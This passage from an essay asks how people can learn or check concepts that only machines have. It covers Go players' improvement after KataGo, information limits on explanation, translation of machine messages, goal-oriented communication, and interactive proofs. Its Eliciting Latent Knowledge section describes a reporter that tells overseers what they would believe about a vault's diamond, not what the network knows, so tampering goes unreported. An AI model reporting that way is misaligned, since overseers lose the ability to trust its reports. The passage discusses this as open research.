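- They looked at later parts of the opening. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, but moves 21 to 50 had improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorized sequence would no longer help. These replies had improved too.
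- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records before 2016, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

No single test rules out memorization. For example, a player might remember a program's second choice, which would count as different from KataGo's choice. But together the tests make it unlikely that memorization explains everything. Players seem to have learned something they can apply to new positions, as the working definition of a concept requires.

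Go players may have improved without learning machine-only concepts. Go programs give them immediate feedback on any move they want to try, which could help them use familiar concepts more accurately. Similarly, a chess player who practices with a program that points out every missed fork will become better at spotting forks without learning a new concept. To test whether Go players learned a new concept, researchers would have to identify a particular concept in a Go program and check whether players' choices changed in the positions where it applies.

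Shin and colleagues do not settle what caused the improvement, since other things may have changed after 2016. The measure of quality is also biased. KataGo estimates the chance of winning from a position with near-perfect play on both sides, so it gives no credit for a move that is slightly worse in theory but very hard for a human opponent to answer. Players who came to think more like a program would score higher even if they won no more games against people. However, KataGo is far stronger than any professional, so much of the measured improvement is probably real.

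### When teacher and student find different things similar

Someone who learns a concept from examples has to decide which new cases resemble them. A machine can therefore choose examples that are clear under its own measure of similarity but mislead a person who judges similarity differently.

Suppose a machine wants to teach when a chess position calls for a quiet move. It has six positions, A to F. The first three call for a quiet move and the other three for an attack. The machine places them in a row, with similar positions next to each other:

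A B C D E F

The machine shows the student A, labeled "quiet," and F, labeled "attack." A student with the same row in mind will correctly label B and C "quiet," because they are closer to A, and D and E "attack," because they are closer to F.

Now suppose that a person finds different positions similar and would arrange the row like this:

A D C B E F

From the same two examples, this person labels C and D "quiet" and B and E "attack." Only C and E are right, so they still do no better than guessing after the lesson, even though the machine's labels were correct and they reasoned sensibly from them.

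If the machine knew how the person arranged the positions, it could choose better examples. Showing A and C as "quiet" and D and F as "attack" would be enough for the person to get both B and E right. Three examples would not be enough, because the two kinds of position alternate along the person's row in four runs, and each run needs its own example. The mismatch therefore doubles the number of examples needed, but the concept can still be taught. With a larger mismatch and thousands of positions, the person could need more examples than anyone has time to study.

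The same thing could have happened in the chess trial. Schut and colleagues chose positions in which AlphaZero's activations satisfied a concept's conditions, then gave each grandmaster four of them per concept to study. They suggest that people and AlphaZero connect different concepts with the same positions. Four positions that share a concept in AlphaZero's activations might look to a grandmaster like four unrelated problems, and no labels showed which positions belonged together.

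A better lesson would use the student's mistakes to find out which positions they confuse, and choose the next examples accordingly. Schut and colleagues propose something similar, letting players try a different move in each puzzle and see how AlphaZero would reply. In the retinal study, Delavari and colleagues instead turned what they saw in the network's visualizations into differences that people could understand, such as darker areas and more blood vessels. This made the lesson short, but it could include only differences that the researchers had noticed and described.

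## What explanation can convey when concepts are not shared

People could use the lesson about men's and women's eyes because they can see dark areas and blood vessels. If an explanation uses only distinctions that its listener can already make, those distinctions limit how much the listener can learn from it about the machine's concept.

### The information limit

Suppose that 100 cases look exactly alike to a listener, and the machine's concept applies to 30 of them. An explanation that depends only on what the listener can see must treat all 100 in the same way. The listener's best strategy is to answer "no" every time, which is right in 70% of cases. The uncertainty that remains about each case is

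−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits

where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The explanation can tell the listener that the concept applies to 30% of these cases, but making it longer or clearer will not help the listener find them.

The general rule is called the data processing inequality. Let M be whether the machine's concept applies to a case, L everything that the listener can distinguish about the case, and E the explanation. I(M; L) is the number of bits by which knowing L reduces uncertainty about M. If E depends on the case only through L, then someone who knows L learns nothing more about M from E, so I(M; E | L) = 0. There are two ways to add up what L and E together reveal about M:

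I(M; L) + I(M; E | L) = I(M; E) + I(M; L | E)

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

I(M; E) ≤ I(M; L)

An explanation can still be useful within this limit. Suppose there are another 100 cases that the listener can tell apart from the original ones, and the concept applies to 95 of them. The listener can now answer "no" for the original group and "yes" for the new one, and be right 82.5% of the time. Someone who could not tell the groups apart would do best by always answering "yes", and would be right 62.5% of the time. Knowing which group a case belongs to provides 0.37 bits of information per case about whether the concept applies, and leaves 0.58 bits unknown.

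### New distinctions

The inequality no longer applies once the listener gets information about a case from a source other than L. The simplest such source is the machine's own "yes" or "no", which supplies all the missing 0.88 bits, but only for a case the machine has classified.

An instrument can work without the machine. Suppose a detector lights up for 40 of the 100 cases, including 27 of the 30 to which the concept applies. A listener who answers "yes" when it lights up and "no" otherwise will be right 84% of the time, and the listener's uncertainty about whether the concept applies falls from 0.88 to 0.54 bits. For the odd-number rule, a detector for attribute c would remove all the uncertainty.

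Whether examples and practice help depends on why the cases look alike. If they send exactly the same light to the listener's eyes, practice cannot help. If the images differ in a way the listener has not noticed, labeled examples may teach them to use the difference, which would add a distinction to L. This is probably how the people who learned to tell men's eyes from women's did it.

The limit hardly matters in chess because both players see the whole board, which determines any chess concept that depends only on the position. If the grandmasters failed to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, they still had the necessary information, but they may have needed better examples, more time or more calculation than a person can do. The inequality applies to what someone with unlimited ability could work out, so it can show that an explanation must fail but not that one will succeed.

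Some researchers would rather build models that use the listener's concepts from the start. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a model whose user has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. Each word must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The model's output must depend only on the concepts those words name, so that changing the background of a picture can't change the answer. The model must combine those concepts in ways the user can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

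They report that language models designed on these principles perform as well as comparable opaque models, and conclude that models need not trade accuracy for interpretability. But the information limit restricts how far this can extend. In the example of 100 cases, a model that used only the listener's distinctions could not be right more than 70% of the time. When a machine-only concept improves performance, either the vocabulary has to grow or part of the model has to work outside it.

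### Messages that produce the same beliefs

Even when a listener has a suitable concept, someone still has to match it with the machine's. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied programs that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two programs drive cars that must cross an intersection without colliding, though neither can see the other. The programs might report their coordinates at every step, or only announce when they enter and leave the intersection, and a person reading the numbers can't tell which.

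No one speaks both this language and English, so there are no translated texts to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead treat two messages as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. They score a translation from a machine message z to a human phrase z′ by

q(z, z′) = average of D( β(z) ‖ β(z′) )

Here β(z) is what a listener who hears z should believe, expressed as a probability for each possible situation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The average covers the contexts in which the message is likely to occur.

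They contrast this with choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly. In a version of their example, a speaker sees a large square, a large hexagon or a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small." The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many," which describe the number of sides. Under the belief criterion, the best translation of "hexagon" is "many," which leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the octagon, a divergence of 1 bit. "Few" would rule out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. But "few" makes the listener think of the square and pull the correct lever, "large," while "many" gives only an even chance of pulling it.

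The phrase that works best is therefore a lie. Andreas and colleagues choose the belief criterion because they want people to understand the machine as well as cooperate with it. They also prove a limit on how much this choice can reduce the reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the listener acts rationally on what they believe, and the average divergence is at most D, then translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). With D in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69), a divergence of 0.02 lowers it by at most 0.2. When D is 0.5 or more, the limit guarantees nothing, because the reward can't fall by more than 1 anyway. The divergence for the hexagon is in that range.

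The score also shows when no good translation is available. In the example of 100 cases, a machine message meaning "my concept applies" narrows the possibilities to 30 cases. The listener's best phrase leaves all 100 open, so the divergence is log₂(100/30), or about 1.7 bits. The method would still return that phrase, because it always picks the best one from a fixed list, so users need the score to judge whether the translation is good.

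Andreas and colleagues collected nearly 400 driving games between people and used them to build a simulated human listener, whose judgments matched real people's 77% of the time. Given a message and two possible situations, the listener picked the one the sender had been in 77% of the time with human messages but only 57% of the time with translated machine messages. Guessing would give 50%. Translating each machine message into the phrase people most often used in the same situations did worse still, at 45%. In a simpler game about naming colors, the listener did slightly better with translated machine messages than with human ones. Andreas and colleagues infer that the program had found a better way to describe colors and that the translation preserved it.

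### Concepts that change together

Two concepts can produce the same beliefs in ordinary cases and still be different. Suppose every dog in a collection of photographs is standing on grass, and nothing else is. Within that collection, a machine's representation of grass would match the human concept of a dog perfectly. Deleting a dog from a photograph and leaving the grass would show that the two concepts are different.

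*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* therefore asks what happens under intervention. It imagines giving a person one knob for each of their concepts, such as an object's color and its shape, and a display of the machine's representations. The person turns the knobs and gives a representation the name of whichever concept moves it. In the simplest case, this works under two conditions:

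- Each named representation responds to only one of the person's concepts. If it mixes color and shape, neither name fits.
- It responds in a consistent direction. A representation that depends only on size but jumps up and down as an object grows would be very hard to interpret.

Some concepts affect each other, and any match between human concepts and a machine's representations has to preserve those effects. People know that heating a piece of metal changes its color. If heating the metal changed a machine's representation of temperature but not its representation of color, a person would be wrong to call those representations "temperature" and "color".

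Aligned representations are also much easier to identify. With ℓ yes-or-no concepts, changing each one once is enough to find the matching representations, so 20 concepts take about 20 trials. If the machine mixes the concepts arbitrarily, separating them can take up to 2^ℓ examples, which is more than a million for 20 concepts.

A match of this kind doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A tool could extract concepts that correspond perfectly to a person's while the model bases its decisions on something else. The test is also one-sided, since the person varies only their own concepts. A concept that only the machine has might never change in isolation, and then the person wouldn't name or notice it.

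*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a criterion closer to the working definition of a concept. A translation is sound if both words apply to the same objects, as "black" and "noir" do. All three criteria test for a match with something on the human side, so they can show that a machine-only concept has no translation but can't supply one.

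### Cooperating without a common language

People can sometimes get what they want from a machine without translating anything. A computer connected to an unfamiliar printer can try one file format after another until the right page comes out. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) generalizes this strategy.

Their model has a user, a server that may be able to help, and a referee who decides whether the user's goal has been achieved. The user doesn't know the server's language. A server counts as helpful if at least some user could achieve the goal with it. "Sensing" is the user's ability to tell, perhaps with the server's help, what the referee would decide. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a user who can sense progress can achieve the goal with any helpful server:

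1. List all the possible ways of communicating with the server.
2. Try the next one on the list.
3. If there is no progress toward the goal, discard it and go back to step 2.

They show that sensing is also necessary for tasks that end after a fixed time. In tasks that repeat forever, the user can act on a wrong guess and correct it later. For example, someone who misreads a foreign weather forecast gets wet a few times and then learns to read it better. But the chance to correct a guess later doesn't help when a single mistake would be fatal.

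An earlier paper, *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), describes a user with little computing power and a server with a great deal. The user wants to solve a problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The user can solve the hardest problems in this class with any helpful server, because the user can check the server's answers. For problems outside the class, no method works with every helpful server.

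Trying every possibility can take impossibly long. As Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, explain, a server might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a secret password. A password of 40 bits has about a trillion possible values, and the user can't avoid searching through them. But few servers are designed to keep people out, so Juba and Sudan also take expectations into account. Let Q be the probability that the server's designer gives to each way of communicating, and P the probability that the user gives to it. Their agreement is

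α = sum of min(P, Q) over all the ways of communicating

Suppose the user gives 50% each to methods A and B, while the designer gives 20% to A and 80% to C. Their only overlap is the 20% that both give to A, so α is 0.2. Juba and Sudan prove that the time needed grows only as a power of 1/α, so even a small overlap can make communication practical. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share many of their users' expectations about how to communicate. This may be why people can usually instruct them without a long search.

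The user in this theory learns the server's language only in the sense of getting results with it. Someone could win chess games by following a program's advice without ever acquiring the program's concepts. According to *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009), such communication is possible when the parties' goals are compatible and verifiable. If the user's check on progress is fallible, the same strategy will settle on whatever passes the check.

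### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a case in which the check goes wrong. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos look good. But some plans produce a video of a safe diamond because someone has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video accurately, the network must represent the tampering in some way, and the problem is getting the network to report it.

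An obvious solution is to add a "reporter," a part that reads the network's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

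- The direct translator converts what the network represents into human concepts. If the network records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a person would be fooled. Errors in the training answers favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 videos, the direct translator matches 99.5% of the training answers and the human simulator matches 100%.

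The information limit applies exactly to the human simulator, because its answers depend only on what a person can see. If 100 videos look alike and tampering occurred in 30 of them, it gives the same answer for all 100. The direct translator could supply the missing 0.88 bits per video. The diamond and the vault are shared concepts here, so sharing a concept doesn't ensure that a machine will report truthfully about it.

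Better answers in the training data help only up to a point. People could operate the vault themselves, set traps for other people and label the videos with what they did. A reporter could still pass this test by simulating a more careful observer who looks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the network might still learn some things faster. People could even adopt the network's model of the world, but that model might contain nothing they recognize as a diamond.

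Christiano and colleagues therefore turn to how the reporter computes its answers. They mainly propose penalizing reporters for features that a human simulator would need and a direct translator would not. A penalty on computing time should favor the translator, because it may only have to look up something the network has already computed, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole video.

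This fails if the network's model is large enough. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion steps. A translator that has to check a million parts of the network needs fewer steps than the simulator, but one that has to check 10 trillion needs more. Christiano and colleagues find this idea more promising than the others they examine, because a clever choice of difficult training cases might still give the translator an advantage. They also suggest comparing answers across cases. If a reporter reports tampering when it is visible, but reports none in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, the mismatch is a reason for suspicion. However, a reporter could also learn to make its answers consistent.

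These counterexamples are imaginary, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They reject any method that could plausibly fail because they want one that still works when machines are far more capable than people. That standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but a method that doesn't meet it might still be useful for present models.

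According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, researchers most often use some variation on asking the model what it thinks. Natural language autoencoders are at least not rewarded for pleasing a person, but their descriptions still include false claims.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, now looks for mechanistic explanations of what networks do. It hopes to use them to detect and correct misaligned behavior without relying on the model's answers. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls this an ambitious bet. The work is still a research program, and the original problem remains open.

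### Assurance without understanding

Even without a trustworthy translation, it may be possible to check that a machine is right. In a classic illustration of interactive proofs, a friend tells someone who can't distinguish red from green that two otherwise identical balls have different colors. The colorblind person holds the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who saw no difference would be right half the time, and would answer correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the colorblind person can be confident that the colors differ, though they still can't see the difference.

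The same method works for the 100 cases that look alike. Someone could number them where the machine can't see the numbers, shuffle them, and ask the machine twice which 30 its concept applies to. Picking the same 30 both times by luck is practically impossible, so a match would show that the machine makes a real distinction that the listener does not. It would not show what the distinction is or whether it is useful, since the machine might be responding to scratches on the cards.

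The 2008 result about PSPACE depends on more powerful proofs of this type. A user with little computing power asks the server a series of partly random questions, and a server that is wrong will almost certainly contradict itself. If it does not, the user has good reason to trust an answer they could not have found or followed.

Mathematicians can get stronger assurance from a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Readers who trust the checker don't have to understand the proof or trust its author. They still have to understand the theorem, because the checker can accept a proof even if the theorem is not the one the author meant to state. The theorem must therefore be stated in concepts from C_H, but the proof can depend on machine-only ideas.

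Mathematicians disagreed about the value of such assurance long before AI wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. William Thurston later argued that the controversy that followed reflected people's desire to understand why the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of well-known open problems, and many of these proofs have versions that a computer can check, so mathematicians now face the choice between knowing that a result is true and understanding why much more often.

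A checked proof differs from a bare answer because people can study all its steps. Someone may eventually find the main idea and explain it in familiar terms. But a proof with a million small steps is a poor starting point for that work, as is a complete record of a network's arithmetic.

How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what people want from the machine. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues mention aims including learning from a model, controlling it, predicting its output, verifying its decisions and finding the causes of its failures. Proofs are best suited to verification. Someone who needs a theorem for further work can use it as soon as the checker accepts the proof. An engineer can likewise rely on a proof that a control program never opens two valves at once, and doesn't need to know how the program decides when to open either.

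Proofs are less useful for the other aims. Someone who knows only that a theorem is true can't apply the idea behind it to another problem. A proof about the valves can support control by ruling out one dangerous action, but it doesn't help anyone predict what else the program will do or find the cause of a fault elsewhere. Such a proof also requires an exact statement of what should never happen. Nobody has exactly defined "the diamond is still in the vault" in terms of a network's activations, and doing so would require the translation that the vault's owner lacks.

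Checking an answer is also different from checking the machine that produced it. If a model has written a hundred correct proofs and then gives an answer that nobody can check, the proofs don't guarantee that the answer is true.
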